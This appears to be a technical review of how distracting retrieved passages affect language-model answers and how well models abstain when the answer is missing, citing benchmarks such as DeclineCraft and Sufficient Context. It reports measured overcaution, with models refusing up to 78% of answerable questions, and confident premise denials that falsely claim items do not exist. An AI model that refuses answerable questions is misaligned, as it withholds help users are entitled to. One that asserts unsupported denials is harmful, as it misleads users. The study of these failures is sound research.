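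Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a model's attention can collapse onto too few words, making its output degenerate, and that random text might prevent this. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) found a more ordinary explanation. They first reproduced the effect with the original set-up, in which the instruction limited the answer to five tokens and required "NO-RES" if no document contained it. The program also cut off every response after 15 tokens. Many of the responses counted as wrong were unfinished sentences or needless refusals.

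Given only the passage containing the answer, Llama 3 8B responded with placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, 73.6% of the time and scored 14.6%. With 12 random passages added, it scored 68.7%. The extra text had stopped this malfunction, which made noise appear to have a large benefit.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the models' own chat format, raised the limit to 100 tokens, and removed the length instruction and the refusal option. The next table compares results for the passage containing the answer alone and for the same passage with 14 random ones before it.

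| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, with random text | Revised prompt, alone | Revised prompt, with random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random text lowered every model's score by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a second revised prompt, which allowed the model to say it was unsure, Qwen2.5 gained two points from random text and Llama 2 lost five. Random text may slightly raise or lower scores for a particular model and prompt, but not enough to justify adding random documents to a working system.

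The original experiment also compressed its models to 4-bit precision. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the compression didn't cause the effect, although Llama 2 gained only 0.1 points at higher precision, as the table above shows.

Their result also casts doubt on how much harm related passages do. The 2024 figures for those passages came from the same faulty prompt, and Mazuryk and colleagues repeated that part only with the original wording. Later work gives good support to the finding that related passages do harm, but the loss of 11 to 14 points from one passage could be an overestimate.

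#### Seven kinds of noise

Wu and colleagues also reported that some noise helps. Their taxonomy has seven types:

- semantic noise, meaning off-topic text
- datatype noise, such as web links and code mixed into the text
- illegal sentences, which are random words strung together
- counterfactual noise, which states a false answer
- supportive noise, meaning closely related text without the answer
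- orthographic noise, such as spelling mistakes
- prior noise, a false assumption in the question itself

The first six types of noise were tested by adding them to a document containing the answer. Llama 3 8B averaged 86.6% with that document alone, 45.6% with counterfactual noise and 85.4% with supportive noise. Meaningless sentences raised its average to 89.9%. Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern, dropping from 86.5% to 34.0% with counterfactual noise.

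Related text did little harm, only 1.2 points for Llama 3, probably because of the multiple-choice format. Models chose among the correct answer, two false alternatives and "Uncertain", so they couldn't answer with a wrong person named in a related passage unless that person was among the options. Counterfactual documents, however, support one of the false options. The format therefore makes related text look less harmful than it would be if models had to write their own answers.

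One model also accounts for most of the average benefit of meaningless sentences. On RGB questions, Wu and colleagues report a mean gain of 7.5 points across eight models, but Llama 2 13B rose from 29% to 72%, while the other seven gained about 2.4 points on average. A score of 29% is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so Llama 2 was probably failing at the task's format, as Llama 3 did with the five-token prompt. When Wu and colleagues compared responses by hand, they judged the reasoning clearer with the added noise in 37 of 100 cases and clearer without it in 31, which is weak support for their view that noise improves reasoning.

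### Measuring how distracting a passage is

The label "distractor" covers passages that nearly every model ignores and passages that mislead most of them. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the label with a number. They give a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, with the instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is then

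DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the refusal. A passage that the model confidently rejects scores close to 0, and one that almost always draws an answer scores close to 1. The calculation is cheap because the model only has to read the prompt and doesn't have to write anything.

One example question is which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). The distracting passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls its connection to the song a popular misconception. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B overlooked the denial and answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even when the prompt also contained the right passage.

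The formula counts any answer as distraction, including a correct one from the model's memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it only to compare passages for the same question, where memory should affect all the scores about equally. They compute the scores from a prompt without the answer, so they checked separately that the scores predict errors when the answer is present. They paired the passage containing the answer with one weak distractor (a distraction score below 0.2) or one hard distractor (above 0.8), and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages.

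| Model | Accuracy with the answer-bearing passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

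Adding one hard distractor lowered scores by 6 to 12 points. This is the best estimate of the effect of a single well-matched distractor on models of this generation, because the answer appears once in every condition and its position averages out. Larger models lost less, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced Llama's loss by less than one point.

To find out which passages are most distracting, Amiraz and colleagues compared retrieved passages with four kinds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The first kind discussed a related topic, the second described a hypothetical situation with a different answer, the third mentioned a wrong answer in order to deny it, and the fourth offered a wrong answer as uncertain ("the pyramids may have been built by..."). Among the written passages, the uncertain statements were the most distracting on average and the related-topic passages the least.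 It seems that a passage does much harm only if it mentions a candidate answer, and that hedging or even denying the answer doesn't prevent the harm.

Ordinary retrieval followed by a reranker produced the most distracting passages overall. Irrelevant passages at the top of a ranking distracted models more than those further down, and reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting. A stronger retriever will find the answer more often, but the irrelevant passages it returns are also more distracting. For about 48% of the questions, however, one of the other methods produced a more distracting passage than reranked retrieval, so a test built only from search results misses some of the hardest cases.

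The models largely agreed about which passages were distracting. Amiraz and colleagues take this to mean that the effect depends much more on the passage than on the model. The Willie Nelson example suggests a narrower reading: models rank passages similarly but differ greatly in how often a given passage misleads them.

### How many distractors it takes

Modern systems may put hundreds of passages in one prompt. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed one passage containing the answer in prompts of a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. They filled the rest with either a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky or random Wikipedia passages, and replaced a growing share of this filler with related passages that lacked the answer. This design controls for both repetition and length.

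Accuracy fell steeply as the share of related passages in the filler rose from 0% to 10%, and then fell slowly. Gao and colleagues measure this by dividing the loss over the first 10% by the total loss from 0% to 100%, so a steady decline would give 0.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions with the repeated-sentence filler, the ratio was 0.58. Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-Next-80B showed the same general pattern, though each condition had only 200 questions, so individual points on the curves are uncertain.

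They explain the shape through attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier words when it produces the next one. The weights add up to one, so each distractor takes weight from the answer. Let p be the share of related passages. The weight on the answer-bearing passage is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the pull of the filler if it took up all the remaining space, b is the pull of related passages in the same space, and c is the pull of the instructions and the question. Because the weights are exponential, a moderate difference in how well two texts match the question becomes a large ratio between b and a. A difference of 4 in the model's internal scores, for example, makes b about 55 times as large as a.

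With that ratio, and ignoring the small terms, replacing a tenth of the filler with related passages cuts the answer's attention weight to 16% of its original value. Replacing half cuts it to 3.6%, and replacing all of the filler cuts it to 1.8%. The first tenth therefore accounts for 0.86 of the total drop. The measured ratio for accuracy is lower, at 0.58, perhaps because accuracy doesn't follow attention exactly.

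A tenth of a 128,000-token prompt is around 100 passages, far more than most systems retrieve at once. The Llama 2 results from 2024 are more informative for short prompts, though the reservations about their prompt still apply. When the answer was next to the question, adding the first related passage caused 73% of the loss that 18 passages caused. When the answer was at the start of the prompt, it caused 32%. Both shares are far larger than the one eighteenth expected if every passage did equal harm.

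### Reasoning models

A model that reasons at length before answering has more chance to notice that a passage concerns the wrong year or person. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps. Its benchmark adds either a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a distractor that a language model wrote for the specific question to existing tasks. A filter removed distractors that would help solve the problem. Three of the eleven task sets involve retrieved documents. The results below are for five reasoning models on those three sets, without a distractor and with one written for the question.

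| Model | SealQA, clean | SealQA, distractor | MultihopRAG, clean | MultihopRAG, distractor | MuSiQue, clean | MuSiQue, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 59.2 | 77.0 | 31.0 | 82.0 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 | 41.4 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 37.6 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 64.3 |
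| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 54.4 | 41.5 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 75.0 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on two of the sets and almost nothing on the third, which was where gpt-oss-120b lost the most. No model was robust on all three sets. Random documents lowered scores much less, by at most three points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, which the study design doesn't explain. One random document cut its MultihopRAG score from 70% to 41%, lower than its score with the written distractors.

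Losses of 50 points are much larger than the 6 to 12 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured for one hard passage. MultihopRAG and MuSiQue require several facts per question, so a distractor can interfere at more points, and a document written for a particular question may be more misleading than anything a search would return. These scores are better evidence of what can fool a reasoning model than of how often models are fooled in use.

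The drop of "up to 80%" in Lee and colleagues' abstract needs the same caution as the 35% in *The Power of Noise*. It's the relative fall in one small model's harmonic mean over all eleven sets, which include tool use and tests of bias. A single very low score can dominate a harmonic mean, and this model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that task, the same calculation gives a drop of about 51%.

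Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer. This seems to conflict with PRGB, where turning on Qwen3-30B's reasoning mode raised its score by almost 14 points. Both results could be true if reasoning helps on average but the longest chains of reasoning occur on questions the model was already likely to get wrong.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost relatively little accuracy to distractors in *QMFOL*, but that test used logic problems with no retrieved documents. On questions with documents, the most recent closed models are GPT-5.2, which Jain and Vedam tested by changing individual passages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models have newer successors, so it is uncertain how much accuracy today's models lose to irrelevant documents.

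### Training and filtering

The easiest way to improve accuracy is to write a better prompt. Mazuryk and colleagues raised Llama 2's accuracy by 20 points by removing the length limit and the refusal option and using the proper chat format. That is a larger gain than any of the training methods below achieved when the answer was in the prompt. A general instruction against distractors is less reliable. When Lee and colleagues tried this with the small model Qwen3-4B, its average changed by between −6% and +2%, depending on the type of noise.

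Training is the main alternative. In 2024, Yoran and colleagues trained models on prompts with both relevant and irrelevant passages to teach them to use the relevant ones and ignore the rest. Amiraz and colleagues built on this by choosing the irrelevant passages for their distracting effect. They trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the prompts had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting ones. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary search results, with and without a reranker. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions show the source of the gain.

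| Training passages | Accuracy, answer in the prompt | Accuracy, answer missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56.7 | 12.8 | 40.3 |
| Search results | 62.4 | 21.0 | 46.9 |
| Reranked results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 |

Training with hard distractors gave the best overall score, but when the answer was in the prompt, which is the condition that measures noise robustness, it scored 3.4 points lower than training with ordinary reranked search results. On PopQA, another question set, the gap was 3.9 points. The loss wasn't universal, since the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better with hard distractors on three of the four question sets even when the answer was present. These prompts still contained distractors, so the results don't strictly measure the loss on clean inputs.

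Most of the overall gain comes from prompts where no passage has the answer. The training data supplied the correct answer for these prompts too, so the model learned to answer from memory when the documents were useless. This helps on tests that score only correct answers, but refusal tests reward declining to answer such prompts, so developers who need a model to abstain should be careful with this kind of training.

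Reinforcement learning has produced mixed results. Lee and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for picking out the helpful information in its reasoning as well as for answering correctly. With written distractors, this raised its scores on the three document sets by three or four points each (MuSiQue, for example, rose from 17.5% to 20.5%). With random documents, it lowered two of the three scores slightly. They report their largest average gain for this model, 55.4%, with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the individual scores implies a gain of about 25%. Ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered the model's average score by at least 32% for every type of noise.

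*OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the retriever's scores into the model's attention calculation, so that words from a document with a low score have less influence. A standard system uses these scores only to choose which documents enter the prompt. OpenDecoder can also use scores from a separate ranking model and an estimate of how well the search went. Mo and colleagues train the model on prompts that mix documents of varying relevance, and report that it beat standard RAG and other methods on five question sets at several noise levels.

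The scores have a weakness that training may only partly correct. OpenDecoder divides each document's score by the highest score in the prompt, so the best document always gets a value of 1, even if every document is irrelevant. Scores of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 become 1, 0.95 and 0.90, which hides that the search failed. A distractor that scores 0.82 also gets slightly more weight than a document that contains the answer but scores 0.80. Findings by Amiraz and colleagues suggest that this is common, since the irrelevant passages that a retriever ranks highest tend to be the most distracting.

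Filtering removes suspect documents before the model reads them. Gao and colleagues found that in long prompts, filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, and that removing related distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained. The attention formula explains why. In the example above, cutting the share of related passages from 100% to 50% raises the answer's weight from 1.8% to only 3.6% of its undisturbed value.

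A filter that removes distractors can also discard the passage containing the answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.6% with the answer-bearing passage alone and 73.9% with a hard distractor beside it, so a perfect filter would gain 6.7 points. That gain would disappear if the filter removed every distractor but also discarded the answer-bearing passage in about one prompt in twelve, and the model failed on those prompts. On prompts without a distractor, a filter that discarded the answer 5% of the time would lower accuracy by about four points.

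## Refusing when the answer is missing (negative rejection)

When the retriever misses the answer or a filter discards it, the reader receives only distractors and should abstain. On RGB's English questions, the best model of 2023 abstained 45% of the time. That figure means little by itself, because a program that printed the refusal sentence for every question would score 100%. RGB's rejection test has no answerable questions, so it can't detect over-refusal, which is abstaining on a question that the system could have answered.

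### How to make a question unanswerable

The simplest method is to leave out the passage with the answer and supply only distractors, as RGB does. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) uses the highest-ranked passages that contain none of the accepted forms of the answer. This string check can miss an answer that is worded differently. As with RGB, the model may also know the answer from memory.

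Another method keeps the passage but alters it. RefusalBench, which Muhamed and colleagues published in 2026, changes pairs of questions and passages so that the model should refuse. According to Setiawan, refusal accuracy on its questions with several documents was below 50%. An altered passage still matches the question closely, so a model can't pass just by noticing a change of topic. In RefusalBench and a similar benchmark, FaithEval, the model is told to answer only from the supplied documents, so any answer from memory counts as a failure.

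The remaining method is to ask about facts newer than the document collection. UAEval4RAG (Peng and colleagues, 2025) generates six types of unanswerable question, one of which draws on recent news that the database lacks. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) includes questions whose answers changed after the models' training ended, though it supplies no documents. If a fact is newer than both the collection and the training data, the model can't know it from either source. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) bases its benchmark on this principle.

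### Two rates instead of one

Thakur and colleagues measure refusals on two separate groups of questions:

correct abstention rate = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

attempt rate = answers attempted on answerable questions / all answerable questions

The over-refusal rate is one minus the attempt rate. A program that always refuses has a 100% rejection rate on unanswerable questions and a 0% attempt rate on answerable ones, and a program that always answers has the reverse. Neither rate depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. An attempted answer can still be wrong, so the test also needs a third measure, accuracy on the answerable questions.

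Combining the two rates into one number hides a good deal. Thakur and colleagues also report a balanced F1 score, which treats both groups as equal in size. With A for the attempt rate and C for the correct abstention rate, it is

P = A / (A + 1 − C)

F1 = 2PA / (P + A)

where P is the share of attempted answers that fall on answerable questions. A program that never refuses has A = 1 and C = 0, which gives P = 0.5 and an F1 of 66.7%. Scores therefore start much higher than they seem to. Qwen3-Next, which abstained on only 13% of the unanswerable questions, still got 69.4%.

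An experiment with RefusalBench's prompt shows why both rates are necessary. Thakur and colleagues gave six open models that prompt and the top retrieved passage for each of 542 Minecraft questions. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that let them use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions. The top passage was the question's source in just 46% of the answerable cases, so many of the refusals followed the instruction to use only the documents. Users would still have received no answer to questions that the model could often have answered.

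### DeclineCraft

The video game Minecraft suits a test of missing knowledge because its developers keep adding items and its wiki records when each page appeared. Thakur and colleagues saved 2,642 pages from the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and split them into 11,612 passages, the only text the retriever can search. The unanswerable questions draw on a second collection of 170 pages created after that date.

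A language model writes both kinds of question in the same way. It reads three random passages from the old collection and invents a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A search then finds passages related to the scenario, in the old collection for an answerable question and in the new one for an unanswerable one. The model lists facts from one of these passages that the older text doesn't state, then writes a question whose answer is one of those facts, chosen at random.

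One resulting question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the item was added to the wiki only in July 2025. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so the retriever returns passages that contain many plausible numbers.

A second model checked every candidate against the old collection. Thakur and colleagues also reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones, which mentioned things the game doesn't have, such as steel. The final set has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. A classifier that saw only the phrasing, with the names of game items removed, could barely tell the two groups apart (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a model can't pass by recognising the style of an unanswerable question.

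They tested 27 models, 13 of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. Each answered the questions without retrieval, with one search that returned five passages, and with iterative retrieval, in which the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could trigger up to two more rounds. The prompt allowed models to use their own knowledge and instructed them to refuse if neither that knowledge nor the passages contained the answer. The table gives the averages and the results for selected models, in percent.

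| Model | Correct abstention, no retrieval | Correct abstention, one search | Correct abstention, iterative | Attempt rate, one search | Accuracy, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 40 configurations | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 | 97.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no thinking | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 95.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
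| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 97.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no thinking | 2.3 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 99.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 99.4 | 72.0 |

Retrieval helped even though no passage contained the missing fact. One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The average attempt rate also rose, from 90.6% to 97.3%, so the models weren't simply becoming more cautious. Perhaps a model can check a retrieved list of horse armour and find that copper is missing, whereas from memory alone it has only a weak signal of whether it has information about the item.

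Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correct abstention rate but refused more than a fifth of the answerable questions. In one case it replied that its context didn't include what scares cave spiders, even though the top passage described them as "scared of armadillos". Gemma 4 31B abstained almost as often on the unanswerable questions and refused fewer than one in twenty of the answerable ones. At least on this test, a model can have a high correct abstention rate without refusing many answerable questions.

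#### More searching, fewer refusals

Iterative retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and significantly raised it in none, while average accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. After one search, it correctly said that the context didn't contain the answer. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, claimed that this was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and listed three sizes.

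Part of the decline may come simply from having more text. Across 11 models, average correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. Doubling the passages produced about five of the twelve points lost, but this division is rough because iterative retrieval also changes the queries and adds a step in which the model reflects on what is missing.

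Better retrieval had a similar but weaker effect. For 12 models, adding query rewriting and a reranker to the standard retriever lowered average correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. The direction was the same for all 12 models, though few of the individual comparisons were significant. This fits Amiraz and colleagues' finding that a reranker makes the irrelevant passages in a prompt more distracting. Plain keyword search had the lowest accuracy and the highest correct abstention rate, 59.4%.

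#### Size and release date

Larger models answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between accuracy and total parameters across the 20 open models. Correct abstention showed no significant association with size (−0.24, p = 0.31) or, across all 27 models, with release date (−0.16, p = 0.42). With only 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of size in either direction. The results are good evidence that choosing a newer or larger model of the kind tested doesn't fix abstention. They don't show how the largest commercial models behave, because the closed models in the study were smaller, cheaper ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

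### Premise denial

When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and so would provide no armour points. It then gave the value for golden armour. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial, an unsupported claim that the thing in the question doesn't exist. The model's sources were too old to include the item, so a user who may have just seen it in the game gets a confident but false answer. The correct abstention rate counts premise denials as failures.

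Premise denials were common, making up 32.4% of the responses to unanswerable questions without retrieval, 13.8% with one search and 17.5% with iterative retrieval. If they counted as correct refusals, the three average scores would rise from 17.1%, 56.4% and 46.4% to 49.5%, 70.2% and 63.9%. Retrieval would still raise the average, and one search would still score higher than iterative retrieval, but the ranking of models would change. After one search, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%, but with premise denials counted they would score 72.0% and 73.9%.

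Whether thinking appears to reduce correct abstention also depends on the scoring rule. Without retrieval, turning on the thinking mode significantly lowered correct abstention for 8 of 13 models, with an average drop of 14 points across all 13. Under the lenient rule, the average change was instead a gain of 1.9 points. When the same models answered the same questions with and without thinking, thinking changed 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. A model that starts out doubting whether an item exists seems able to reason its way to certainty that it doesn't. In a different setting, AbstentionBench also found that models abstained less after training for reasoning.

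With one search, thinking had almost no average effect on correct abstention because it raised the rate by 11.6 points among the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same amount among the other seven.

The strict rule is better for a changing subject, because absence from an old document is poor evidence that something doesn't exist. But this depends on the prompt. The models were never told that the game might contain items newer than their knowledge, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether such a warning would reduce the denials, though a developer could easily try it. A denial is also sometimes right, as with the questions about steel that the reviewers removed, so a model trained never to deny a premise would fail on such questions.

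The categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. Three annotators labelled 70 responses, and the model judge agreed with the majority on 96% of them. The annotators agreed with one another much less (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most of the disputed responses began with the requested refusal sentence, then denied that the item existed.

Models can also guess the answers to some "unanswerable" questions. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends before any of the new pages, earned 19.8% of the available marks on them without retrieval, probably by assuming that new items follow old rules. For example, if iron tools accept an enchantment, copper tools may well accept it too. Thakur and colleagues deliberately kept these questions because a lucky guess doesn't show that the model knows the answer. However, a player might prefer a guess to a refusal if the model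 labelled it as a guess.

### Sufficient context

In ordinary use, nobody has marked the questions as answerable or unanswerable. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a property that a system can estimate from the question and the documents alone. A question Q has sufficient context C if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

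The definition doesn't depend on knowing the correct answer. A text that says Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient for the question of which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A text with a false answer is also sufficient, as long as the answer is of the right kind. Joren and colleagues accept this because a deployed system has no reference answer to check against.

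They used a model to label contexts in bulk. On 115 difficult examples labelled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt was right 93% of the time. With so few examples, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Many benchmarks identify distractors by checking whether the reference answer appears in the context, and this method matched the human labels 80.9% of the time.

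The rater found that large parts of common test sets lack sufficient context. The share with enough information was 77.4% in FreshQA, whose creators supply web addresses for the answers, and 44.6% in MuSiQue, whose developers call its questions answerable and provide 20 passages for each. (Joren and colleagues cut every context off at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference.)

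On the 115 human-labelled examples, they compared responses with and without sufficient context, in percent.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
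| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Only 63 examples had sufficient context and 52 did not, so each response moves these figures by almost two points. Claude's 3.2% represents two wrong answers. Even so, Claude made far fewer errors than the others when the context was sufficient and more than twice as many as GPT-4o when it wasn't. Whether a model makes few errors with sufficient context is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will refuse to answer without it. The models date from 2024, and all have successors.

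Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less with retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without documents and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. This seems to contradict DeclineCraft, but the rates cover all questions, including those the documents answer. The figures appear to come from FreshQA, where 22.6% of the contexts were insufficient, so a model that abstained only when it lacked information would also have a rate near Gemini's 18.6%. A drop in the overall abstention rate can therefore mean that retrieval is working. Showing whether retrieval also causes unsupported answers requires separate rates for questions the documents answer and questions they don't.

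#### Why insufficient context is not a reason to refuse

A system could use the rater as a gate and refuse whenever the context is insufficient, but this would discard many correct answers. On the larger question sets, the strongest models were right in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. In others, the documents supplied a fact the model lacked, and the model filled in the rest from its training. In still others, the rater had wrongly judged the context insufficient.

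A gate that refused every question with insufficient context would have discarded about half of GPT-4o's correct answers on HotpotQA. About 44% of the contexts in that set were sufficient, and GPT-4o answered 71.9% of the questions correctly with sufficient context and 59.5% without it. It therefore got about 65% right overall, and 33 of those 65 percentage points came from questions with insufficient context.

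Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's label with the model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they estimate confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model repeatedly whether an answer is correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they ask for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. A logistic regression then estimates the risk of an error:

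P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s)))

Here c is the confidence, s is 1 if the rater judges the context sufficient and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from questions with known answers. The system refuses if the risk exceeds a threshold. A medical service could set a low threshold and answer few questions, while a quiz assistant could set a high one. Because the decision happens outside the model, it can't make the answers worse.

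They measured selective accuracy (the share of answered questions that were correct) at each level of coverage (the share of all questions answered). Compared with confidence alone, adding the label improved selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only the safest questions, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. The label did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, where its regression weight was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so confidence alone already predicted most of its errors. The label is therefore useful for a model that answers a fair number of questions correctly, although much of the method's predictive power comes from confidence.

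### Training models to abstain

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach abstention directly. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from MuSiQue and replaced the answers to 400 of them with "I don't know". When they chose the 400 from questions with insufficient context, abstention on the test questions fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% after it, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. When they trained the model on the same questions with every answer left in place, it never abstained. Apparently, the 1,600 examples with answers strengthened the model's tendency to answer more than the 400 refusals weakened it.

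More elaborate methods do raise abstention. Trust-Align (Song and colleagues, 2025) uses preference optimisation, training a model on pairs of better and worse responses so that it answers only from the documents and otherwise refuses. Abstain-R1 (Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to say "I don't know" and name the missing information. Thakur and colleagues ran both on DeclineCraft with one search. Trust-Align raised the correct abstention rate of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

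The size of that loss depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions a system receives are unanswerable. The untrained model scored 49.1% on all answerable questions and 50.3% on those it attempted, so it must have attempted about 97.6% of the answerable ones. Applying the measured rates gives the following counts, with each partly correct answer worth half. The last column includes premise denials.

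| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 442 | 437 | 21 | 36 | 64 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 204 | 188 | 508 | 89 | 11 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 404 | 254 | 242 | 88 | 12 |

Trust-Align prevents 53 unsupported responses to unanswerable questions but adds 487 refusals of answerable ones. The untrained model would have got about half of those 487 questions wrong, so only some of the added refusals lose a correct answer. But Trust-Align is not much better than chance at picking which answerable questions to refuse. It is right on 52.2% of the questions it attempts, compared with 50.3% for the untrained model, so refusing answerable questions at random would have worked nearly as well on them.

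Abstain-R1 makes a much better trade, losing 38 right answers but avoiding 235 bad ones. It's right on about 61% of the questions it attempts (44.9% overall accuracy divided by a 73.1% attempt rate), so it does refuse more often on questions it would have got wrong.

We can compare the three by giving one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal and minus c for a bad answer. The totals are 442 − 501c for the untrained model, 204 − 199c for Trust-Align and 404 − 266c for Abstain-R1. The untrained model is best when c is below about 0.16, and Abstain-R1 is best when c is between about 0.16 and 1.5. Above that, refusing every question scores higher than all three, so Trust-Align is never the best option.

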